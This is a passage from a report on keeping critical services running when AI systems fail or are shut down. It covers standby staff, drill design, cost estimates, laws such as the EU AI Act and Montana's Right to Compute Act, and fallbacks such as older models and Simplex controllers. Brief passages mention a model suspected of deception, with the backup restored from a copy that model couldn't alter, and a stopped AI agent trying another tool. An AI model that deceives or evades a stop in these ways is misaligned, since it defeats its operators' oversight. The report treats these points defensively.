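| Supervising crew: staff watch the AI and practise regularly | Minutes to an hour | Moderate, mostly practice time | There are too few people for the volume of work |
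| Called-up reserve: trained people with other jobs | One day to several | Low, mostly training and retainers | People are rusty, out of reach or busy elsewhere |
| Written procedures with no assigned staff | Hours for a simple task, weeks for a complex one | Very low | The instructions go out of date, or nobody can follow them |

A team that does some of the work every day is the most reliable backup. Managers can also compare its decisions with the AI's, which may expose degradation that would otherwise go unnoticed. The team should get a random selection of cases, because people who handle only simple ones won't be ready for the rest. The right share depends on the volume people would have to handle in an outage, so the 20% in Park and colleagues' simulation shouldn't be treated as a general target.

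A supervising crew suits work in which a few people make the important decisions, such as running a grid control room, but it can't replace the staff of a large office. If 100 people supervise an AI that does the work of 1,000 and the AI fails, they can cover at most about a tenth of the demand, however well they practise.

A called-up reserve can be much larger, but somebody has to reach its members. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, warns that infrastructure operators often overestimate their backup communications and that voice calls may fail during a long outage. It also cites deepfakes as a reason to verify who is calling. Reservists could have a password for confirming a call-up, and a standing instruction to report to a particular building if they hear that the AI is down and can't reach anyone.

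Written procedures worked for the young operator in Trygar's account of the Town of X-Ray, but that operator was already on duty and knew the plant. An organisation with no assigned staff first has to find people, and those people need equipment they can work by hand. Virginia Wright of Idaho National Laboratory told Congress that water utilities' ability to work by hand must not be "digitized away" as the utilities modernise.

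### How often do people need to practise?

Some of the best evidence on refresher training comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving after someone's heart stops. Like taking over from an AI, CPR is something people rarely do and have to start immediately. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to practise on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. Each session allowed at most three two-minute attempts. To pass the test a year later, people had to get the depth, speed and release right in at least 90% of compressions.

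| Time between sessions | People who performed excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

*Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and suggests that every six months may be enough. This fits fairly well with the trial, where the three-month and six-month groups also did about equally well and the big improvement came from monthly practice.

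Monthly practice is hard to sustain, though. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a guideline on teaching resuscitation, cites a study in which attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. An employer can avoid much of this problem by fitting six minutes of practice into a normal shift, but that doesn't work for reservists who have another employer. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that total training hours matter less than how trainers space and reinforce the training, though many of the studies had design weaknesses.

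The right interval between training sessions also depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in opening a patient's airway or using a defibrillator declines four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skill in inserting a dialysis catheter only after a year. Using one interval for all standby staff would probably mean training some too rarely and others more often than they need.

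Airlines have decades of experience keeping crews ready. An airline captain over 40 has to pass two days of simulator sessions every six months, according to Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*. Under US federal rules in the eCFR, crew members who miss their recurrent training or checks become unqualified and need retraining before they can fly again. A standby workforce could copy that rule by no longer counting anyone who missed the last session as available.

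What operators practise matters too. A NASA-led study described by Werfelman (2015) gives some support to Park and colleagues' claim that automation erodes pilots' mental skills more than their manual ones. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 16 airline pilots could still fly by hand even if they seldom practised, but they were worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The sample was small, but the result suggests that plant operators should spend more of their practice time working out what is wrong than flipping switches.

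Reservists may go a year without doing the job. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification. The students' median time for 12 stitches had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and their errors from 42 to 56. They tried again after a break of about five minutes and were as fast as a year earlier, but the quality of their work was still lower. Experienced people might lose less skill, but an organisation that calls up reservists should still expect their speed to return before their accuracy, and have someone check their early work.

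### What a useful drill contains

In a useful drill, the AI is switched off, people handle the normal volume of work, and the exercise runs past the end of a shift. Someone then compares the results with the impact tolerance.

The public office described earlier receives 100 new applications an hour, takes two hours to switch over and can tolerate a backlog of 1,000. The office plans for staff to make 80 decisions an hour, which would keep the backlog within that limit for 42 hours. In a drill, they manage only 60. At that pace the office would reach its limit after 22 hours, but an eight-hour drill would end with a backlog of 440 and look like a success. People would notice the problem only if somebody did this calculation or the drill continued into the next day. A longer drill also tests the night shift, and whether the people who take over can understand the notes left for them.

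Many exercises are much shorter. EPA (2026) called its national drill for water utilities "A Day without SCADA", but scheduled it as a two-hour webinar. The Institute for Security and Technology has so far only suggested a "Day Without Internet", in which small operators would run their services by hand. A full day would be a much better test, but staff would also have to switch off any AI installed on the plant's own computers, because it could keep working without the internet.

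GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American grid, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). They responded to simulated cyber and physical attacks for two days, and senior officials held a discussion on the third. The exercise tests whether people know whom to call and what to decide, but it doesn't show that they could run the grid without their usual software. *2026 PJM Grid Security Drill* (Gerber, 2026) describes plans for a drill that would come closer to testing this. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, scheduled it for a single shift, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on November 17, 2026, and the scenario included the loss of one software tool.

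Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024) says that few grid companies would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. The US Department of Energy's Liberty Eclipse exercise avoids this problem by using an isolated power system on an island in New York. Specialists acting as attackers carry out real attacks on it, and the utilities' staff have to restore the power. This is more realistic than GridEx, but far fewer organisations can take part. The American Public Power Association names eight public utilities that attended one of these exercises.

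Hospitals have also run large drills. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes an exercise at six hospitals and other sites with 600 participants and 30 evaluators and controllers. Staff had more than four months to prepare, and they used the time to print phone numbers and make backup copies of patient records. This preparation was probably as useful as the drill, but a real outage would not give staff four months to prepare. The Department of Energy's (2026) guide to a communications drill includes a "no-notice" option, in which participants get no briefing.

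A drill on a live service can hurt people if the manual method fails. An organisation can limit the danger by starting with one site on a quiet day, deciding in advance when to stop, and keeping the AI running in the background so that staff can return to it quickly, but these precautions all make the drill easier than a real outage. For an ambulance service, where a delay can kill someone, it would be better to play recorded calls from a busy day to a team working without AI. This tests the team at real call volumes without endangering patients, though recordings and simulators can't include a fault that nobody thought of.

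The best time for the first full drill is before the AI takes over, while experienced staff can still do the work. For example, an organisation could put the AI in charge only after staff had run the service without it for 72 hours within an agreed limit on errors, and then repeat the drill every year. If staff took 30 minutes to get the service under control the first time and two hours the third, managers would know that the skill was fading. Passing a 72-hour drill would not prove that staff could cope with a safety shutdown lasting months.

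### The price of covering 40% of demand

Suppose a service needed 1,000 staff before AI and now needs 100. The government wants people to be able to handle 40% of normal demand. All figures in this example are invented.

- The service runs on weekdays, and 400 people working at the old pace can handle 40% of demand.
- The 100 remaining staff are busy with callers and with restoring the AI, so they don't count.
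- An employee costs $88,000 a year, or $400 for each of 220 working days.
- Keeping the manual software, forms and records usable costs $0.7 million a year under either arrangement.
- The AI costs the same to run however many cases it handles.
- An outage lasts 20 working days and does $5 million of harm a day to the firm, its customers and the public.
- Handling the most urgent 40% of cases prevents $3 million of that harm a day.

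With a daily share, 400 full-time staff do 40% of the work by hand all year. They cost $35.2 million, or $35.9 million including their tools.

A called-up reserve needs more people. If reservists work at 80% of the old pace, slightly worse than Schildt's students on their return, the service needs 500 of them. It has to keep 625 on its list if one in five can't come. All 625 train four days a year, like the airline captain. Each training day costs $400 per person in wages and $200 for trainers and rooms, which comes to $1.5 million a year. A retainer of $1,000 each adds about $0.6 million, and four full-time organisers add about $0.4 million. Including the tools, the reserve costs $3.2 million a year. Reservists start work two days into an outage and are paid $3.6 million in total for the remaining 18 days.

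| | Daily share | Called-up reserve |
|---|---|---|
| People | 400 full-time | 625 on the list |
| Yearly cost | $35.9 million | $3.2 million |
| Start of manual work | Immediately | After two days |
| Harm prevented in one outage, minus reservists' wages | $60 million | About $50 million |
| How often an outage must happen for the backup to pay for itself | Six times in ten years | Once in 16 years |

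If such an outage happens once in ten years, the expected loss without a backup is $10 million a year. The reserve costs $3.2 million a year and reduces that loss by about $5 million, so it is worth buying. The daily team reduces the loss by $6 million, which is far less than the team costs. The reserve's cost is also only about 4% of the $79 million a year the firm saved by cutting 900 jobs.

The reserve will cost more as former employees retire or forget the job. If 60 people leave the list each year and each replacement needs three months of training, the training will add $1.3 million a year. The reserve would then pay for itself only if an outage happened at least once every 11 years.

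These averages also leave out the impact tolerance. If people would start to die within hours, a reserve that arrives after two days is inadequate, even if it looks like good value. For such a service, 400 of the organisation's employees could do the work by hand one day a week and other jobs the other four. This would cost about $7.7 million a year, and they could start at once if their other jobs could wait.

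### Why firms buy too little

In the example, the firm might bear only $1 million of the $5 million in daily harm, while customers and the public bear the rest. The reserve would then save the firm about $7 million per outage after wages, or $0.7 million a year if an outage happens every ten years. Because the reserve costs $3.2 million a year, a firm that considers only its own finances will refuse to fund it, even though society would gain nearly $2 million a year.

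Managers have even less reason to pay, because an outage may never happen while they are in the job. If the chance of an outage is one in ten each year, a manager who stays four years has about a two-in-three chance of leaving before one happens. If that manager cuts the reserve, a successor may not know it existed.

A government could make firms compensate customers for outages, so that the firms bear more of the cost. This helps only as long as the firm can pay, and a very large outage might bankrupt it. A levy on all the firms in a sector could also fund a shared reserve, so that none can save money by leaving the others to pay. The reserve would be too small if all the firms lost the same AI at once, unless the levy funded one large enough for that case.

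Small operators may have no money to keep a standby workforce ready. The Institute for Security and Technology has a group working on perverse incentives and on ways to help operators that lack staff and funds. Cheaper exercises help a little. Graham, the security chief of a North Dakota power cooperative, points utilities to a small version of GridEx that they can run between the main exercises, and says it can also satisfy some legal duties to test.

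### Boredom

Standby work is dull if the AI works well. Staff may have the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described, and ambitious staff may leave for more active jobs. Those who stay may not be the people an organisation would choose for an emergency.

Handling real cases in rotation, for example one week in four, helps standby staff stay ready. Trainers can also insert simulated faults at unpredictable times. But staff who see many simulated faults may mistake a real one for another test, so somebody has to tell them immediately after each exercise that it was a test. Real cases also take time, and a team busy with them can't stop to handle an outage unless managers have agreed which work can wait.

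### When several services call the same people

A reserve can look adequate in every organisation's plan and still be far too small, because several organisations may be counting on the same people. Suppose a hospital, a water utility and a benefits agency each list 300 reservists, but the lists contain only 500 different people. Each organisation can pass a drill held on its own. If an AI that all three rely on fails, they will need 900 people but have only 500 to call on, and only 400 will come if one in five can't.

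Separate drills would never reveal this double counting. In March 2024, companies including Mastercard, AT&T and Southern California Edison practised for a cyberattack with the US government. Axios' *Major companies put U.S. cyber defenses to the test in simulated attack* (2024) called it the first known exercise across these industries. Most earlier exercises had involved a single industry. A joint drill exposes double counting only if the organisations actually call their reservists or compare their lists.

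Agreements to lend staff have a similar weakness. American power companies send repair crews to one another after storms, and ASIS International (2024) reports that an earlier GridEx exercise led to the idea of doing the same after cyberattacks. This works for storms because most of the country is unaffected. After a correlated failure, neighbouring companies and cyber reserves such as the National Guard's may have few people to spare.

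A regional register could fix part of the problem by giving each reservist one duty that takes priority over any others. An organisation could then count only the people assigned to it, and the government could decide in advance which services may take reservists from others. Some employers would object to sharing staff lists, and military units might have to keep theirs secret. A register also can't increase the number of people available, so it would help to recruit reservists from work that can stop for a month, such as marketing or routine audits, and to leave nurses and water operators in their current jobs.

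## Do laws require services to work without AI?

Hardly any law clearly requires services to work without AI. Banks, power companies and hospitals in many countries have to plan for computer failures, but most can meet those rules with a second computer system. In 2025, Montana's legislature considered making operators of critical infrastructure test a way of working without AI, but removed that duty before passing the bill.

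### What *The Law of Stop* found

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding rules on stopping an AI system or service. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the AI. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. That split depends partly on Perez counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. When the harm was physical, technology was missing far more often.

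None of this shows whether a service could continue after someone stopped its AI. Perez addresses that question only in a footnote with three American examples: a security rule for health data, two cybersecurity standards for the power grid, and a handbook for bank examiners. Perez finds that they set goals for recovery but that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The health rule, for instance, requires a plan to protect electronic patient data in an emergency, not a plan to treat patients. Three examples are too few to establish whether laws require services to work without AI, especially as more demanding rules exist.

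Perez proposes several new duties. Makers of physical equipment that an AI controls would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. While the AI was unavailable, hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep up a minimum service specific to their sector, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining water supplies. The authority that can order an AI stopped would need a similar plan for its own work. Organisations would also have to keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them.

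The manual control is probably the easiest of these to require, but someone still has to use it. Perez writes that in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man trapped on an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The minimum service matters more for human backups, but Perez doesn't require people to provide it, and software without AI would apparently be enough.

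### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez cites a bill that does mention backups, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider further measures, including moving an operation that depends on the AI "to a backup system or an earlier version of such technology".

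The secretary could consider that measure and still leave it out. The bill also applies only to companies that sell access to AI, and only if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A hospital or waterworks that used the AI would have no new duty. The company would notify it, if practicable, after the secretary ordered the shutdown. An earlier version of the same model might also have the fault that prompted the order.

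Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again in 2027.

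### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety-related parts of water, energy and traffic systems. Article 14 requires these companies to give human overseers a stop button or a similar way to interrupt the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act can therefore require a waterworks to switch off its AI without requiring it to have another way to run the pumps.

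Article 15 comes closer to requiring a backup. It requires suppliers to make their systems as resilient as possible. The ways of doing this "may include backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, so both are optional. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, describe a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely. An AI system could therefore have such a plan and still leave a town without a service when it stops.

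Even these duties don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. An amendment published in July 2026 delayed the start for critical infrastructure and several other uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

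### Rules for banks and power grids

Operational resilience rules might implicitly require services to work without AI, because they apply to the service rather than the technology. Perez's footnote leaves out some of the most relevant rules.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. It broadly requires them to have plans for continuing critical functions when their computer systems or suppliers fail, and to test those plans regularly. They also need a way to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. A bank could probably meet these requirements by planning to switch to another company's AI.

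British rules require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify the important services whose disruption would harm customers or markets, set an impact tolerance for each, and test whether they could stay within it during a severe but plausible disruption. If a bank that lost its AI could do that only by using people, the rules in effect require it to have those people. This is the best reason to doubt Perez's finding. But it applies only if the bank accepts that losing the AI is plausible, and the bank can choose a second AI instead of people. Shelby's ratings of AI components, which were partly meant for British firms, could show when a bank has made that choice.

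Grid operators in North America have to give more concrete proof. One reliability standard requires control centres to be able to move their work to a backup within about two hours, and to test this every year. The backup is usually a second control centre with similar software, so a fault in an AI used at both sites could disable both. Another standard, on restarting the grid after a blackout, requires a restoration plan, tests of the power stations that can start without power from the grid, and regular training for operators. This is the closest of these rules to a human backup, but operators could probably meet it while using AI to plan the restart. CISA's CI Fortify goes further in preparing utilities to work in isolation, but it is voluntary.

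None of these rules appears to require anyone to prove that a service works with every AI switched off, so Perez's finding probably applies beyond the three examples in the footnote.

### The duty that Montana dropped

The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contained much of what Perez wants. It required anyone who used an AI to control critical infrastructure, even in part, to be able to return control to people "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to test a plan for continuing to operate without the AI, and review it every year.

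MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that lawmakers later removed the shutdown requirement. According to the Montana Legislature, the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested a committee amendment that put a "risk management policy" in the title. The governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still incorrectly describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

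The final wording, in the Montana Legislature's enrolled bill, requires the operator only to write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the AI. The operator must consider a recognised framework for managing AI risks, and a plan written for federal requirements counts as compliance. The law doesn't require a fallback or a test, and it sets no penalty. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". It doesn't define that term, so it may not cover AI that schedules pumps.

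The rest of the Act could even hinder a stronger rule. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An operator could argue that a duty to keep a manual fallback fails that test.

Other states have focused on AI developers or human oversight. According to Perez, laws in California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. A 2024 California bill, which was vetoed, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes another California proposal, which would require a person to approve an AI's actions in critical infrastructure before the AI carried them out.

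| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show | Is testing compulsory? | Would another computer system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI | People can interrupt the AI, and it copes with faults | Yes, but only of the AI | Yes, though a backup is optional |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms | Plans for continuing critical functions | Yes | Yes |
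| UK resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other firms | Important services stay within their impact tolerances | Yes | Yes |
| Grid standard on lost control centres | Grid operators | Control can move to a backup in time | Yes | Yes, usually a second control centre |
| Grid standard on restoration | Grid operators and some power stations | A workable plan for a restart | Yes, of key equipment | Only partly, because operators also need training |
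| Montana bill as introduced | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Operations can continue without that AI | Yes | Yes |
| Montana law as passed | Users of "critical" AI in such facilities | A reasonable risk policy | No | It requires no backup |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | The largest AI suppliers | They can shut down their AI | Not of any backup | Yes, if the secretary required a backup at all |

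No text in the table requires that people be able to deliver the whole service. Even Montana's original bill would have allowed another computer system as the backup.

### Why a specific duty might help

A government can cause an outage by ordering an AI shut off. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Perez reports that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access didn't return until July 1. One model had been public for three days and the other was open only to a small group, so few critical services can have depended on them. A similar order could do serious harm if it shut off a model that had been dispatching ambulances for three years. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar worries among businesses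 about the AI Kill Switch Act.

Recovery goals don't cover a government order to shut down an AI model. A bank that plans only to restore its model within four hours has no plan for when the government won't let it restore the model. A specific legal duty to keep services working without AI would require such a plan and make a necessary shutdown easier to order.

Ordinary negligence law might already create a duty in some cases. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if

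B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of the harm and L is its size. Htin applies it to human oversight, but it works for backups too. In the earlier staffing example, a court could find that the firm should have had the called-up reserve if the chance of an outage was one in ten each year, but not if it was one in 20. Nobody knows the true chance for a new AI, and courts rule only after the harm. Many also limit claims for purely financial losses. A written duty would tell firms in advance what they need.

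### Why it might backfire

Small operators could struggle to pay for training and drills. If these cost $100,000 a year, a town with 500 households would pay $200 per household. Regulators could let neighbouring towns share trained staff, though that wouldn't help if their systems all failed at once.

A duty to prepare backups could also delay AI systems that are safer than what they replace. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gave more time. Suppose an AI would save 20 lives a year in a region's hospitals, and preparing a backup delays it by six months. Ten people would die whom the AI would have saved. If the backup would save 30 lives in an outage that happens once in ten years, it would save an average of three a year and take more than three years to make up for the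 delay. Regulators could avoid most of this loss by letting hospitals use the AI immediately, provided the hospitals kept enough experienced staff until the backup had passed a test.

A more serious problem is that a firm could meet Montana's final wording with a document that nobody reads. A very strict rule can fail too. Htin warns that a regulator who demands something people can't reliably do is setting them up to break the law. If the law required staff to match an AI's full speed, operators would either give up the AI or pretend to comply.

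A rule about AI alone would miss most of the outages that have tested manual backups so far, including those caused by faulty software updates and storage failures. Companies would also argue about what counts as AI. Montana's law, for example, exempts cybersecurity and networking tools. General resilience rules avoid these arguments but let a firm count a second AI as its backup. It would probably work best to keep the general rules and add one compulsory scenario, in which a firm loses all its advanced AI at once. That seems well worth the cost for services whose failure could kill people within hours, but much less so for services that could be suspended for a month.

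### What an enforceable duty would have to specify

An inspector can't easily check whether a policy is "reasonable", but can check whether enough water reached the town. For a utility whose AI runs the pumps, an enforceable duty might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Responsibility:** The utility has to comply even if a supplier runs the AI.
- **Scenario:** Every AI system stops without warning, including older versions, and stays off for 30 days.
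- **Minimum service:** Customers get 60% of the usual volume, safe to drink, with hospitals first.
- **Switchover time:** Manual work starts within two hours of the failure, including the time it takes to notice.
- **Permitted tools:** Staff may use ordinary controls and software that work on site without AI or outside links.
- **People:** The utility lists the staff for every shift, and no other vital service may count on them.
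- **Testing:** Staff run the service without AI for 24 hours each year, at normal demand, on a date the regulator chooses.
- **Failure:** The utility has three months to fix the problem. After that it must run part of the service by hand every day until it passes.
- **Return to AI:** A named official decides when the AI may restart, and on what evidence.

The test is much shorter than the 30-day scenario, so the regulator would also need to check the staff list and the stocks of chemicals and fuel. A benefits agency's minimum service would also need a limit on wrong decisions, because otherwise staff could reach the required volume by approving every claim.

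If a utility fails, requiring it to do more work by hand is probably better than fining it, because customers would end up paying the fine and staff would get no practice from it. The regulator would also have to decide which ordinary rules, such as deadlines for routine reports, staff may break during an outage. The power to restart the AI also needs to be assigned carefully, since Perez found no AI law in force that settles who may authorise a restart.

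## When would a simpler machine be a better backup than people?

A simpler machine is usually the better first backup when the work is fast or high in volume and the fault affects only one AI model. People matter more when the machine backup might share the fault, when nobody trusts advanced AI any more, or when someone has to decide who gets a reduced service. Two of the cases below, an order against two AI models and an outage at three AI companies, were real losses of AI, while the San Francisco case began with a power cut.

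### The case against people

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Its human backups, after a few years with little practice, can make 2,000 a day and get 4% wrong. They would make 80 mistakes a day and leave 8,000 people waiting. An older AI model that can make all 10,000 decisions but gets 2% wrong would make 200 mistakes a day and leave nobody waiting. For most services the older model is clearly better, and people might do worse in a crisis, when they are tired and demand is higher.

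Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, makes a similar argument about emergencies in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* Santoro writes that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and suffers from the same biases and missing information that the AI was meant to correct. In one example, an AI looks for terrorist threats while responders notice which white vans are driving oddly. Santoro would build those cues into the model beforehand instead of leaving people to apply them under pressure. People would still set the goals, decide what counts as a risk and monitor the results.

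This is a good argument against relying on human oversight to correct a working AI. It is weaker against human backups, because the cues in the model disappear when the model stops. It still suggests that organisations should design the fallback before they start using the AI.

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 partly supports Santoro. Waymo's driverless cars were held up waiting for the company's remote staff, and Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. But no machine was ready to manage the junctions, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that police had to do it by hand.

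### An older model

The easiest machine backup to arrange is often an earlier version of the same AI. A proposal called "safe fallback" would have regulators require AI suppliers to prepare to switch to one, much as hospitals have to keep generators. If a supplier learned that its newest model might be helping with cyberattacks, it would send customers' requests to an older, weaker model and adjust the instructions to suit it. Customers would add human checks until the danger had passed. The switch could take seconds if the supplier and its customers had tested it.

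Parts of such a backup already exist. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set up an automatic switch that passes questions on some risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was used in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When the US government's order of June 2026 led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers could have moved to an older model that evening, though this would have been risky for those who had never tested it on their own work.

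An older model can replace a newer one that has had a bad update or that a government has banned. It can't help if the supplier goes bankrupt or if the data centre that runs both models fails. It may also have the same flaw as the newer model, because the supplier probably trained them in similar ways. But it can be a good backup if people suspect the newer model of deception, because a weaker model may be less able to deceive and researchers have had longer to study it. The supplier would need to restore it from a copy that the newer model couldn't have altered.

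Capacity could be a problem too. Suppose the newest model handles 10 million requests an hour, and the supplier keeps enough chips running for the older one to handle 2 million. After switching to the older model, the supplier can serve only a fifth of the demand until it moves more chips over, so someone has to decide which customers, such as hospitals, to serve first.

### A model from another supplier

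A second supplier can take over if the first goes bankrupt or has a local outage. The customer installs software that can send requests to either model and that switches to the second when the first stops responding or fails a regular test. Both models need access to the same records, and staff have to learn the typical mistakes of each. The Pentagon, which had relied on one model, took about seven months to finish replacing it.

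Suppliers can also fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Individual outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time. An infrastructure fault affected Claude until 9:16, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Public information at the time didn't establish a common cause. Some customers who had paid for all three could still have found none of them working.

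Even a small overlap in failures greatly reduces the benefit of a second supplier. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, they are down together for less than an hour a year. If one in ten of the first supplier's failures also stops the second, they are down together for more than nine hours a year.

Two models can also make the same mistakes while both are running. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A firm that compares two models' answers to detect silent degradation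 would therefore miss many cases in which both are wrong.

The size of this effect is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such findings can change drastically depending on how researchers define "independent" and which models and questions they include. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people working separately might also agree on them more than a third of the time. But a customer shouldn't assume that a model from another company will make different mistakes. And if a government shuts down advanced AI because it distrusts the technology in general, it will probably have to shut down a second supplier's model too.

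### Fixed rules and ordinary control software

Conventional software is less likely to share an AI's faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, reports that operators of digital controls in nuclear plants worry most about software faults that affect every identical copy, and that their established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and recommends backups that use different methods or sensors.

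Both papers build on a design called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components:

- A high-performance controller, which can be an AI, normally runs the system.
- A simple controller, which engineers have designed to keep the system safe, stands by.
- A decision module switches to the simple controller if the AI's actions might become unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable.

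At a waterworks, the AI could run the pumps freely until the tank fell to a set level, and then a simple controller would take over and turn them on. That level must be high enough that the tank doesn't run dry before the pumps start refilling it. If that takes ten minutes, the controller must take over while at least ten minutes' worth of water remains.

This arrangement doesn't require proof that the AI is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a way to limit what the AI can do, because testing can't cover every situation. The switch is automatic, so it works at any hour. It also works during an outage, after a supplier withdraws, and in a shutdown of all advanced AI, provided that the simple controller and the decision module run on site and contain no AI themselves.

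However, the decision module needs a safety limit that it can measure, such as a minimum water level in a tank. No sensor can detect an unfair decision about benefits. The module will also fail to switch if an attacker falsifies the tank reading. And it won't respond to an AI that gets worse without crossing the limit, such as a pump scheduler that wastes electricity but never lets the tank run low.

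Any switchover also has to cut off the old AI completely, or the AI and its replacement could send opposite commands to the same pump. Perez points out that after someone stops a model, other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued, and that an AI agent that loses one tool may try another.

### Stopping safely

A safe stop works after almost any kind of AI failure, as long as it doesn't depend on the AI. It suited air travel in November 2026 because most passengers could wait. It is less suitable when delay does harm.

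In August 2025, a fraud-screening system at the payments company PayPal failed, and German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits. It isn't clear whether the system used AI. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a newspaper report that the banks blocked more than €10 billion, though a banking source gave Reuters a wide range for the total. Blocking the payments gave the banks time to check them, but honest online merchants got their money late, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*.

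Perez suggests a milder version, in which certain actions become final only after a delay. A bank might hold large transfers for an hour so someone could cancel them, while small payments could still go through immediately. The delay limits the damage an AI can do before anyone notices a fault.

A stop that is safe for one machine can be unsafe when many stop at once. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the blackout affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some driverless taxis blocked others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car separately. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

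### Traffic lights after six kinds of failure

Suppose a city lets an AI run adaptive signal control at 500 junctions, changing the timing of the lights as traffic changes. Conventional systems often use timed plans, such as one for the morning rush and another for the evening. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* describes the main weakness of these plans, which is that they can't detect when the rush begins. Engineers therefore have to allow for early and late peaks, which makes the timing less efficient at both ends of the rush.

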